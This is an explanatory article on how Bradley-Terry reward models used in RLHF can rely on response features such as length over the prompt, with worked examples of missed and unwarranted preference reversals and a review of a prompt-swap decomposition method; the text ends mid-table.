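# Why Bradley-Terry reward models can favour response features over the prompt, and how preferences reverse when the prompt changes

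## How a Bradley-Terry reward model turns comparisons into scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how well the response answers the prompt. Developers train these networks on human comparisons and use the scores to improve language models. The training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one response to the other. A response can be an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another, so the order of two responses' scores sometimes has to reverse when the prompt changes. A reward model can miss such a reversal or reverse the order without good reason.

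### Where the reward model sits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer, without anyone having to write a formula for a good answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following variant of GPT-3. Contractors first wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict which output the labelers would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the labelers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that score higher. This step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

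A reward model can also be used without training the language model further. In best-of-n reranking, a program samples n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that both uses can favour responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too high.

Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in the late 1920s in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Researchers first applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, then to text from 2019, and later to general instruction-following with InstructGPT.

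### The training record and the network

Each training record contains a prompt x and two responses to it, one the rater chose and one the rater rejected. Comparisons are popular because they are easier to give than grades. As Zhao (2026) puts it in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better.

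The label carries very little information, though. In Zhao's example, a rater judging answers to a medical question picks a cautious answer over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The record shows only which answer won, not how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how they would choose between two longer answers. The reward model has to infer all of that from many such records.

The network itself is usually a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that converts its internal state into predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, describes the standard change: remove that layer and put a linear one in its place. The prompt and response go in as a single text, the network computes a vector h at the last token, and the score is

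r(x, y) = w · h + b

where the weights w and the constant b come from training. Sizes run from about 350 million parameters to 70 billion. The prompt can influence the score only through h, which mixes it with the response. So the architecture gives the prompt a route to the score, and training settles how much of the score actually travels along it.

### From two scores to a probability

For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x, the Bradley-Terry model sets

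P(people prefer y₁ to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The quantity inside the brackets is the reward gap. The logistic function σ maps this gap to the probability that y₁ wins, which is one half when the gap is zero, nearly 1 when it is large and positive, and nearly 0 when it is large and negative. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that y₁ wins.

A reward model might compare two answers to a question about vaccines, where answer A is a four-paragraph explanation and answer B is a single clear sentence. Under the prompt "Explain how vaccines work, I have a biology exam tomorrow", it might give A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the odds that people prefer A are about 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.82. If the prompt changes to "In one sentence, how do vaccines work?", the scores might become 0.2 for A and 1.2 for B. The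 gap is then −1.0 and the probability for A falls to about 0.27, so the order reverses, as it should.

| Prompt | Score of A | Score of B | Gap (A minus B) | Probability that people prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam explanation | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| One sentence | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| One sentence, with 10 added to both scores | 10.2 | 11.2 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices probable. For each record the loss is

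loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

and the training procedure lowers its average over the data set. If the rater chose A under the exam prompt, the scores above give a loss of 0.20. If the model had kept the scores 2.0 and 0.5 under the one-sentence prompt, where the rater chose B, the loss would be 1.70. The size of each correction follows the same logic. It is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, so a pair in the wrong order produces a strong push and a pair with a wide correct gap produces hardly any.

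*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that produces this curve. Each response has a fixed true value given its prompt. Each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution across the population of raters, the share who pick y₁ is exactly σ of the gap in true values. (A normal distribution would give a different model, which dates back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927.) Real raters also get tired, misread instructions and disagree about what matters, so the formula is an approximation. Because the derivation defines a response's true value for a particular prompt, it doesn't imply that the response keeps that value when the prompt changes.

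### Scores under different prompts have no common zero

The last row of the table adds 10 to both scores under the one-sentence prompt, and the probability stays put. This holds in general. Let c(x) be any quantity that depends on the prompt alone, and define new scores r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding c(x) to every score for a prompt x leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the probabilities and the loss don't change either. Comparisons within a prompt therefore cannot determine c(x), and each prompt's scale has an arbitrary zero point. In the example, A scored 2.0 under the exam prompt and 0.2 under the one-sentence prompt. These scores alone don't show that A suits the exam prompt better, because another model with identical predictions could give A a score of 10.2 under the one-sentence prompt.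 Both models would agree on the sign of the gap within each prompt, so any test for reversals has to use that sign.

The arbitrary zero does not affect the main uses of a reward model. Best-of-n compares responses to one prompt, so c(x) shifts all the candidates equally. RLHF normally maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting language model. Zhao proves that the ideal tuned model for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r(x, y)/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) multiplies all of these weights by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

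The arbitrary zero does cause trouble when someone combines several reward models. Two models can have the same score gaps but different zeros, so the median or minimum of their scores for a response is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. Even then, zero is only roughly the midpoint between two particular responses' scores, and that midpoint may represent a far better answer for one prompt than for another. Ouyang and colleagues used a simpler fix before reinforcement learning, adding one constant to all scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. This shifts the scores for every prompt equally, so the prompts' zeros remain as unaligned as before.

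### Strict within a prompt, free across prompts

Within one prompt, the model gives each response a single score. Scores have a single order, so the model cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The odds must also multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note that n items have n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only n−1 free numbers to fit them. For four responses to one prompt, that means three numbers for six probabilities.

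The Bradley-Terry formula places no such restriction on scores across prompts, because r(x, y) for one prompt never appears in the same equation as r(x′, y) for another. If we rank the same responses in any order we like for each prompt, and set each response's score to minus its rank, the formula reproduces all of those rankings, including any reversals between prompts. So when a reward model fails to reverse an order, the explanation must lie in the network, the data or the training rather than in the formula.

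The data offer less help here than one might expect. The classical use of the model ranks a fixed set of players who meet again and again. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast two applications to language models. A public chatbot arena compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million contests, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling the "player" is a single prompt-response pair, and it typically appears in one comparison. Picture each prompt-response pair as a dot and each comparison as a line between two dots. A common ranking requires a connected picture, and typical preference data give a scatter of short, separate segments, one for each prompt. (Comparisons between answers to different prompts would join them up, but standard data sets contain none.)

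In practice, the network connects the segments because it scores everything with the same weights. It can score a new response to a new prompt by its resemblance to the training examples. *ResponseRank*, a 2025 paper on learning the strength of preferences, concludes that comparisons between scores are meaningful only for items or features that similar training comparisons connect. The paper makes this point about scores in general, but it is quite relevant to reversals. If the training data contains few prompts for which the shorter answer wins, the network has to extrapolate to a new one, and it may repeat the order it learned from other prompts.

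### Missed and unwarranted reversals

Fix two responses and look at the sign of their reward gap under two prompts, x and x′. Two kinds of error are possible.

A **missed reversal** occurs when the correct order of two responses changes between prompts x and x′ but the reward model's order does not. Suppose a user asks for a quick dinner with plenty of protein, and the two responses are recipes for peanut noodles and tomato pasta. The noodles are the better answer. If the user adds "My daughter is allergic to peanuts," the pasta is clearly better, and a reward model that still ranks the noodles first has missed the reversal.

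An **unwarranted reversal** occurs when x and x′ ask for the same thing but the reward model reverses its ranking of two responses. Suppose one person asks "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and another asks "What's the way to remove a red wine stain from a cotton shirt?" If one set of cleaning instructions is better than another for the first person, it is also better for the second. A reward model that prefers one set under the first wording and the other set under the second has made an unwarranted reversal.

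Both definitions depend only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap. This matters most for missed reversals, because the scores can respond to the prompt and still fail to change order. If the allergy sentence shrinks the gap in favour of the noodles from 1.5 to 0.3, the predicted preference for them drops from 0.82 to 0.57, but best-of-n would still choose the noodles.

Leaving ties aside, a reward model that makes either error ranks the two responses correctly under exactly one of the two prompts. A test set that shows each pair of responses under only one prompt therefore cannot detect either error, and the model will give the correct answer half the time. A model can also avoid one error and still make the other. For example, a scorer that never received the prompt would miss every reversal but never make an unwarranted one.

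## Why the training loss can fall while the prompt is ignored

A reward model could reach a very low training loss without ever receiving the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the make-up of the data. There are far more possible responses than training records, so the same pair of responses almost never appears in two records. The loss falls whenever the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, and a network can achieve that from the responses alone.

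### One prompt per pair

A response-only scorer gives each response a score s(y) that doesn't depend on the prompt. If no response occurs in more than one record, we can set s(y) = 5 for every chosen response and s(y) = −5 for every rejected one. The scorer then ranks every pair correctly with a gap of 10, and the average loss is about 0.00005. It has memorised which responses were chosen and would be no use on new ones. But a model that scored each response by how well it answered its prompt would have the same loss if it produced the same gaps.

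Each training record constrains the reward gap between two responses under one prompt, but not under any other. Two reward models can therefore agree on every record and disagree about the same responses under other prompts, so the data do not identify how reward depends on the prompt. When a response pair appears with only one prompt, Mao and colleagues count the whole preference as prompt-free, because no other prompt can confirm that the preference depended on the original one. They call this a pessimistic estimate.

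Testing on new comparisons doesn't establish whether a reward model uses the prompt, because a response feature that picks the winners in a training set will usually pick them in a test set from the same source. In an experiment from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The chosen response always agreed ("A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected one always disagreed ("My judgement: no"). Standard reward models with a linear last layer ranked every pair correctly on 40 new prompts, even with reworded responses. A scorer that favoured agreement and never saw the statement would have done just as well. (The experiment was designed to test how reward models handle reworded responses, and it suits that purpose.) The same few responses recurred under many prompts, but this repetition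 can reveal the prompt's role only if the preferred response also changes with the prompt.

A useful reward model needs features that carry over to new responses, and the preference label doesn't record which feature decided a comparison. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes an ideal judgement as a list of qualities, such as accuracy or politeness, with weights that depend on the prompt and the two responses. The paper argues that if many of the better responses in a data set are detailed or polite, the model may give those qualities more weight everywhere, including for prompts where they don't matter. This argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test it in a separate experiment.

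### When the longer response wins four times in five

Take a data set in which every pair has a longer and a shorter response. Raters chose the longer one in 80% of the records, and in the other 20% the user had asked for something brief. A length-only scorer sees which response is longer and nothing else, so it gives the longer one the same advantage g every time. Its average loss, using natural logarithms, is

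L(g) = −0.8 log σ(g) − 0.2 log σ(−g)

The slope of this curve is σ(g) − 0.8, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = 0.8. There, g is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the loss is 0.50. Guessing, with a gap of zero for every pair, gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

The length-only scorer has removed more than a quarter of the loss, and it ranks 80% of the pairs correctly. It predicts that the longer response will win 80% of the time, and it does, so its probabilities look well calibrated. All its errors are on requests for brief answers, where the average loss is 1.61, against 0.22 on the rest. A model that also used the request could bring the overall loss close to zero, but a developer who saw only the loss curve and the accuracy would have little reason to suspect a problem. Razin and colleagues' linear-head models reached about 75% on new comparisons from UltraFeedback, a widely used collection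 of rated chatbot answers, so 80% would look respectable. Mao and colleagues trained a real reward model on data with the same 80/20 split, and it quickly learned the length preference.

Now put one pair into the data twice, under two prompts with opposite labels. The longer response wins under x and the shorter one under x′. A response-only scorer has the same gap g both times, so its average loss on the two records is

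½ [ −log σ(g) − log σ(−g) ]

This loss is smallest at g = 0, where it equals 0.69, so no response-only scorer can do better on these records, however large the network. Keeping the length advantage of 1.39 would raise the loss to 0.92. A model that uses the prompt and gives gaps of 3 and −3 has a loss of 0.05.

So pairs with reversed labels distinguish the two kinds of model, but if such pairs are rare, the penalty is small once it is averaged over all the training records. If 2% of the records come from these pairs, they add at least 0.014 to a response-only scorer's average loss, which would be easy to overlook in a total of 0.50.

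### What cancels in the gradient

The loss tells us which solutions are possible. Which of them training reaches depends on the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each correction to the network's weights. As before, the score is r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b, where h is the vector that the network computes at the last token. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write out the gradient for w:

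gradient = −σ(−Δ) · [ h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected) ]

Here Δ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected response, and σ(−Δ) is the probability the model gives to the rejected response being preferred. The square brackets contain the difference between two vectors computed from the same prompt. If the vectors are fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, which Sun and colleagues trace to a 1973 extension of the Bradley-Terry model.

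To see what the subtraction does to the prompt, split the vector into three parts:

h(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + m(x, y)

The first part depends on the prompt alone, the second on the response alone, and the third on how the two fit together. Subtracting one response's vector from the other's gives

[ q(chosen) − q(rejected) ] + [ m(x, chosen) − m(x, rejected) ]

and p(x) has gone. The network may represent in great detail that the user wants a single sentence, but w learns nothing from this unless the network has already combined it with the response, for instance as "this answer is longer than the user asked for". The same cancellation happens in the deeper layers, because p(x) contributes equally to both scores whichever weights we adjust. The response part q has no such hurdle to clear.

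*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B that changed only a demographic attribute in the prompt and kept the response identical. Responses that a language model had written for the "white" version of a prompt scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the "black" one. Responses written for the "black" version also scored higher under the "white" prompt, but only by 0.153. When one response of each kind is compared under the same prompt, the shared 0.153 cancels out of the difference between their scores. The remaining 0.178 is the average amount by which that difference shifts when the attribute changes. The model's scores therefore depend on the prompt, but much of that dependence has no effect on which response ranks higher.

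### How a lesson spreads to other prompts

Razin and colleagues work out what one small training step does to the score of any other prompt-response pair, assuming that the vectors h stay fixed and only w changes. A short extension of their formula covers the same two responses under a different prompt. Write D(x) for h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected), keeping the two responses in the same order throughout. After a step on the record for x, the gap under another prompt x′ changes by

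learning rate × σ(−Δ) × D(x′) · D(x)

If D consists mostly of response features, D(x) and D(x′) point in nearly the same direction and their product is positive. Teaching the model to prefer the four-paragraph vaccine answer for the exam student then also strengthens its preference for that answer when someone asks for one sentence. The training step would push the two gaps in opposite directions only if the part of D that relates prompt to response were strong enough to make the product negative.

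In real training, the vectors change. Hong and colleagues found that the length of w hardly changed during training, while the distance between the two responses' vectors kept growing, so much of the learning happens in layers that the formula treats as fixed. Razin and colleagues trained all the layers in their experiments, and the results still matched their predictions from the simplified case.

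*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of each correction depends on both how wrong the prediction is and how far apart the two responses' vectors are. For the last layer, the gradient's size is exactly the prediction error, σ(−Δ), times the distance. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper limit, assuming that responses with nearby vectors also have similar gradients. But when they compared pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, the pairs with more distant vectors did produce larger gradients.

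A pair can therefore get a weak correction even when the model ranks it wrongly. On RewardBench, a public test for reward models, reasoning pairs had the closest vectors and the smallest gradients. A typical reasoning pair is a correct program and a nearly identical one with a single logical error. Safety pairs, such as a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request, were much further apart. When Xie and colleagues divided each pair's training weight by the distance between its vectors, accuracy on the reasoning category rose by more than 5% in some of their settings.

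The study didn't test changes of prompt, but the arithmetic would apply to two well-written recipes that differ in one ingredient. If the network gives the recipes nearly the same vector, training will make only a small correction, even when an allergy mentioned in the prompt makes that ingredient decisive.

### What is left to learn once a response feature works

The factor σ(−Δ) is 0.5 when the gap is zero, 0.2 at a gap of 1.39, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. It is the same for a given gap whether that gap comes from the model's use of the prompt or from response length. Once length alone has produced a gap of 3 on a pair, that pair has about a tenth of its original influence on anything else the model learns.

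Researchers have also studied this effect outside reward models. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for when a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. In the paper's simplest setting, every example of a class contains the frequent feature, but only some contain the rarer one. Preference data may well be similar, since nearly every pair differs in length and few prompts mention an allergy.

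*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden units trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, standard regularisation and a different optimiser did not change this. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two linked features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces what the network learns about the weaker one. One consequence it lists is "excessive invariance", meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes in a way that matters. A reward model that keeps the same preference when a new prompt should reverse it fits this description.

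In the 80/20 data, the best length-only solution gives σ(−Δ) = 0.2 for the 80% of pairs where the longer response won and 0.8 for the other 20%. The two groups' gradient contributions to the length weight cancel (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8), so the weight stops changing. For a feature that registers whether a response suits the request, the contributions add up to 0.32, compared with 0.5 before training. Learning length therefore weakens the training signal for using the prompt by about a third but doesn't remove it.

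The problem is much worse when the response feature predicts the preferred response more reliably. If the longer response wins 98% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.04. When fewer comparisons in the data contradict a response feature, training can teach the model less about those exceptions.

A large network can also memorise the remaining pairs by finding other response features that pick out the exceptions one by one, as the imaginary scorer with its scores of 5 and −5 did. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons for five passes, until the loss was below 0.04 and accuracy on the training pairs was above 99%. The average of σ(−Δ) can never exceed the average loss, so it was also below 0.04. On new comparisons, the linear-head models still got about a quarter wrong. We can't tell from that figure how many of the errors came from misreading the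 prompt, but by then the models could learn little more about prompts from those 2,000 comparisons.

### When the order flips

For any two responses, we can write the reward gap under a prompt x as

gap(x) = F + P(x)

where F is the prompt-free gap and P(x) is the prompt-related gap. Suppose F is positive, so that the first response leads regardless of the prompt. The second response wins under x only if P(x) is negative and larger in size than F. A prompt-related gap that has the right sign but is too small will narrow the lead and leave the order alone.

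The split needs a convention, because we could add 1 to F and subtract 1 from every P(x) without changing any gap. Mao and colleagues choose F so that subtracting it from every gap leaves each response winning half the time on average across prompts, and they find it by numerical search. With two equally weighted prompts, F is the midpoint of the two gaps. The table applies this to the three pairs of responses from the earlier examples, with invented scores for the stain instructions.

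| Two responses | Gap, first prompt | Gap, second prompt | Prompt-free gap F | Prompt-related gap P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine answers: exam, then one sentence | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.25 | 1.25, then −1.25 | Correct reversal |
| Recipes: no allergy, then peanut allergy | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6, then −0.6 | Missed reversal |
| Stain instructions: two wordings | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15, then −0.15 | Unwarranted reversal |

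In the recipe example, the allergy produces a prompt-related gap of −0.6. This is too small to cancel the noodles' prompt-free lead of 0.9, so the model still scores the noodles higher when the preference should reverse.

In the stain example, the prompt-related gap should be zero. The actual gap is tiny, but it reverses the order because the two sets of instructions have almost equal scores. Unwarranted reversals like this occur when the total gap is small and there is some noise in how the model processes the prompt.

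*Poolwise* (2026) gives an idea of how much noise to expect by reporting how the scores of a released reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, varied across three paraphrases of each prompt. This variation made up about 3% of the total variance in scores, so its standard deviation was about 17% of the overall standard deviation. If the noise in two responses' scores is independent, a pair whose scores differ by one overall standard deviation would rarely change order, but a pair that differs by a tenth of that often would. Noise that shifts both scores equally cancels, as does the variation in average score between prompts, which accounted for about a third of the total variance.

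F depends on the prompts we average over, so it isn't a fixed property of two responses. For example, adding twenty more requests for one-sentence answers would lower F for the long vaccine answer. Mao and colleagues also warn that an additive split may not suit every reward model, so the two parts may not match their true values. The condition for a reversal still holds, since it follows from adding two numbers.

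### Why a reward model may read the prompt anyway

The loss permits response features to dominate but doesn't require them to. Razin and colleagues give a counterexample in the same paper as their agree-or-disagree test. Each prompt described a network of ten points and the links between them. Each response listed the points in some order, and the chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route along the links that visits every point once and returns to the start. The links appear only in the prompt, so an order that works for one network may fail for another.

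A Bradley-Terry reward model with a linear last layer, built on a language model of about a billion parameters, ranked 98% of the pairs correctly on 200 new examples. Memorising the 1,000 winning orders would have lowered the training loss just as far, but the model had learned to check the response against the prompt, even though the training data wasn't designed to show any pair under two prompts. The most plausible reason is that no simple response feature predicted the winners, so the model had no easier pattern to learn.

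Reward models also start from pretrained language models, which have already learned to predict text from what comes before it. Their vectors h should therefore contain a good deal of the part m(x, y) that relates a response to its prompt. However, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the question had surprisingly little effect on mathematics reward models. When one of these models picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. This evidence is indirect, because the models learned from labels of correct and incorrect solutions rather than from Bradley-Terry pairs.

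The model does compare a solution with the question when it has one. Giving it the wrong question changed both the scores and the ranking of the solutions more than giving it no question. Replacing the numbers in the question had the largest effect on the scores, especially on grade-school problems. The model can probably score solutions without the question because a worked solution usually repeats the quantities it needs, which lets the model reconstruct much of the question. A response-only scorer may therefore do well partly because responses contain information about their prompts, so a good result without the prompt is weak evidence that the full model ignores it.

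Mao and colleagues treat a large prompt-free gap as a sign of prejudice and want training to keep it small, which seems too sweeping. A fluent, accurate answer should score higher than a garbled one under nearly every prompt, and a reward model would be worse if it had to relearn this for each new prompt. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of Bradley-Terry reward models, accept that they suit surface qualities that matter for every prompt, such as style and politeness. Length is different because users quite often want shorter answers. A large prompt-free gap does harm when a prompt calls for the opposite order, so we can't tell from its size alone whether a reward model is at fault.

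## Swapping the prompts of a released reward model

We can test how much the prompt affects the reward gap between two responses by replacing the prompt and scoring them again. Mao and colleagues did this with QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly released reward model. They took response pairs from two of its training data sets, replaced each pair's prompt with others drawn at random from the same data set, and compared the new gaps with the original ones. The new gaps stayed centred near their original values, so a response that led by a wide margin under its own prompt tended to lead by a similar margin under the others. Mao and colleagues conclude that the responses dominate the reward gap, and they warn of "catastrophic results" when such a model judges new combinations of prompt and response.

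The paper plots the mean and standard deviation of the gaps under the random prompts, but it doesn't count how many pairs changed order. A stable average can hide quite a few changes. If a pair's gaps average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the order will flip under many prompts even though the average hasn't moved.

### What QRM-Llama3-8B computes

The model is more elaborate than a language model with a single linear output. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 network that already had Bradley-Terry reward training, froze it, and added two components. The first is a set of linear layers that estimate 19 attributes of a response, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code style. (They estimate a whole distribution of ratings for each attribute, but the ordinary score uses only its mean.) The second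 is a small gating network that receives only the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the score is

r(x, y) = g₁(x) · a₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) · a₁₉(x, y)

where a₁ to a₁₉ are the attribute scores and g₁ to g₁₉ the weights. Dorka fitted the attribute layers to ratings and used the Bradley-Terry loss only for the gating network.

The prompt can affect the gap through both the weights, which it sets, and the attribute scores, because the frozen network processes prompt and response together. The gap is a weighted average of 19 attribute differences, so if one response leads on all 19, changing the weights alone cannot put the other one ahead. This could explain some of the stability that Mao and colleagues found, since a response that raters call helpful will often score well on correctness and truthfulness too.

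It also limits what the experiment can show about the Bradley-Terry loss. In their conference slides, Mao and colleagues present the result under a heading about naive Bradley-Terry reward models, but a test of this one model can't support so general a claim. Dorka reports a RewardBench score of 91.2 for the model, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied the frozen network. That was strong for its time, though a high score on this kind of benchmark doesn't rule out missed reversals. Dorka's model card now labels the model an old version and names a successor.

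### Most random prompts have no correct order

Mao and colleagues illustrate the danger with a schematic case in which a reward model has learned the ideal reward gap for every record in its training data. When they swap prompts between records, the ideal gaps change, but the model's gaps barely change because they depend mainly on the responses. As a result, some preferences are too strong or too weak, and others are reversed.

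The vaccine answers fit this pattern. Suppose one training record contains the exam prompt, with the four-paragraph answer preferred to the single sentence. Another contains the request for a one-sentence explanation, with a different pair of answers, and the model fits both records. If we score the first pair under the second prompt, the single sentence should score higher, but a model that relies on the responses still scores the long answer about 1.5 higher.

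The example works because both answers and the new prompt are about vaccines. A random draw from a large data set is more likely to produce an unrelated prompt, such as "Why does my Python loop never stop?" Neither vaccine answer would help that person, so there is no correct order for the model to get wrong. A rater who had to choose might pick the clearer text or choose at random. It's hard to say that a reward model should bring the gap to zero here, or that it should keep the gap at 1.5. Mao and colleagues call the swapped combinations "meaningful queries", which is true of some but probably not most.

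The test therefore measures how much the gap varies on mismatched prompts and responses that nobody has labelled, and it can't count missed reversals. These inputs are also unlike those in normal use, since in best-of-n and RLHF a language model writes its responses for the prompt in question. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and the implied reward is a log ratio of two models' probabilities for the response. Mao and colleagues exclude such rewards from their method because the ratio can be very unstable when the prompt and response don't belong together. An ordinary reward model may be more stable on such inputs, but it hasn't been trained on them either.

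A stable gap also doesn't show that the model ignores the prompt. *Poolwise* reports that when six other released reward models received random wrong prompts, their average scores fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. Between 88% and 99% of responses scored higher under their own prompt than under any of four wrong ones, compared with 20% expected by chance. With the same stock reply in place of every response, the original prompt gave the highest score only about 20% of the time, so the effect came from the match between prompt and response rather than from the prompts alone.

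A drop that both responses share cancels in the gap between their scores, so none of this has to appear there. *Poolwise* makes this point about gap-based mismatch tests in general and cites the one by Mao and colleagues. Its experiments included ArmoRM, on which Dorka based the gating network, but not QRM-Llama3-8B. ArmoRM's combined score fell by 2.3 standard deviations under random prompts. QRM-Llama3-8B is unlikely to behave very differently.

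I think the swap test still supports a narrower conclusion, that most of the preferred response's lead probably came from features of the responses. If that response had led mainly because it suited the request better, removing the request should have shrunk its lead, but on average the lead stayed about the same.

### A split based on coin flips

Mao and colleagues next ask how to divide a given gap into the part that belongs to the responses and the part that depends on the prompt. They assume that the score is a sum,

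r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

where r₂ depends on the response alone. Subtracting one response's score from the other's gives gap(x) = F + P(x) as before. Their slides describe the two parts informally. The prompt-free gap F is the preference the model would have if it didn't know the prompt, and the prompt-related gap P(x) is the extra preference that comes from knowing it.

Many values of F would satisfy the sum, and the paper uses information theory to choose among them. It turns every gap into a coin flip. We pick a prompt and two responses from the data and flip a coin, where heads means the first response wins. The choice of F depends on four such coins.

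| Coin | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| Full preference | σ(gap(x)) |
| Average preference | the average of σ(gap(x)) over prompts, for the same two responses |
| Prompt-free part | σ(F) |
| Prompt-related part | σ(P(x)) |

The mutual information between two coins measures how much the result of one helps us predict the other. It is zero when the coins are independent. Mao and colleagues require the prompt-related coin to have zero mutual information with the average-preference coin, so that no general liking for one response remains in P. They also require the prompt-free coin to share as much information with the average preference as with the full preference, which keeps anything specific to a prompt out of F.

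These conditions allow a split that is useless for understanding the model. If F is −1000 for every pair of responses and P(x) is the gap plus 1000, the sum is still correct, but the prompt-related coin now always lands heads and the prompt-free coin always lands tails. (The paper uses infinite values, which makes this exact.) A coin with only one possible result carries no information about any other coin, so all the mutual informations are zero and both conditions hold.

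To avoid this, Mao and colleagues look for the split in which the prompt-related coin has the greatest entropy, meaning that its result is as hard to predict as possible. A coin is hardest to predict when heads and tails are equally likely. They prove that the following rule, applied to each pair of responses, meets both conditions and reaches the maximum:

average over prompts of σ( gap(x) − F ) = ½

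The earlier table of gaps uses this convention, subtracting F from the gap under every prompt so that the average preference is one half. The proof starts from the fact that F is the same for every prompt, which the paper shows is enough for the second condition. The prompt-related coin has even odds for every pair of responses, so knowing which response the model prefers on average doesn't help predict the coin's outcome, which gives the first condition. Even odds also give the greatest possible entropy.

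The information-theoretic problem doesn't quite imply this rule, because entropy here is a property of the whole data set. We could set F to −1000 for half of the response pairs and to 1000 for the other half, choosing the halves without regard to the average preference. The prompt-related coin would then land heads half the time overall and would still be independent of the average preference, so this split meets every condition of the problem and is just as useless as the first one. Requiring even odds within each pair rules it out. I find that requirement reasonable even without the information theory, since a remainder that favoured one response across all prompts would still contain some prompt-free preference.

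### Finding the prompt-free gap by halving an interval

No formula gives F directly, so Mao and colleagues find it by binary search. This works because every term σ(gap(x) − F) falls as F rises, so the average falls too and crosses one half exactly once. They begin with an interval wide enough to contain F and compute the average preference at the midpoint. If the average is above one half, they keep the upper half of the interval; otherwise, they keep the lower half. They repeat this until the interval is small enough.

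Suppose two responses have score gaps of 3, 2 and −1 under three equally weighted prompts, and all scores lie between 0 and 4. Any gap must then lie between −4 and 4, so the search starts with that interval.

| Trial value of F | Average preference | Next interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.505 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 1.75 | 0.47 | 1.5 to 1.75 |

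After ten trials the interval is narrower than 0.01, and F is about 1.53. Subtracting it from the three gaps gives the prompt-related parts.

| Prompt | Gap | Prompt-free gap F | Prompt-related gap P | σ(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1.53 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| Second | 2 | 1.53 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
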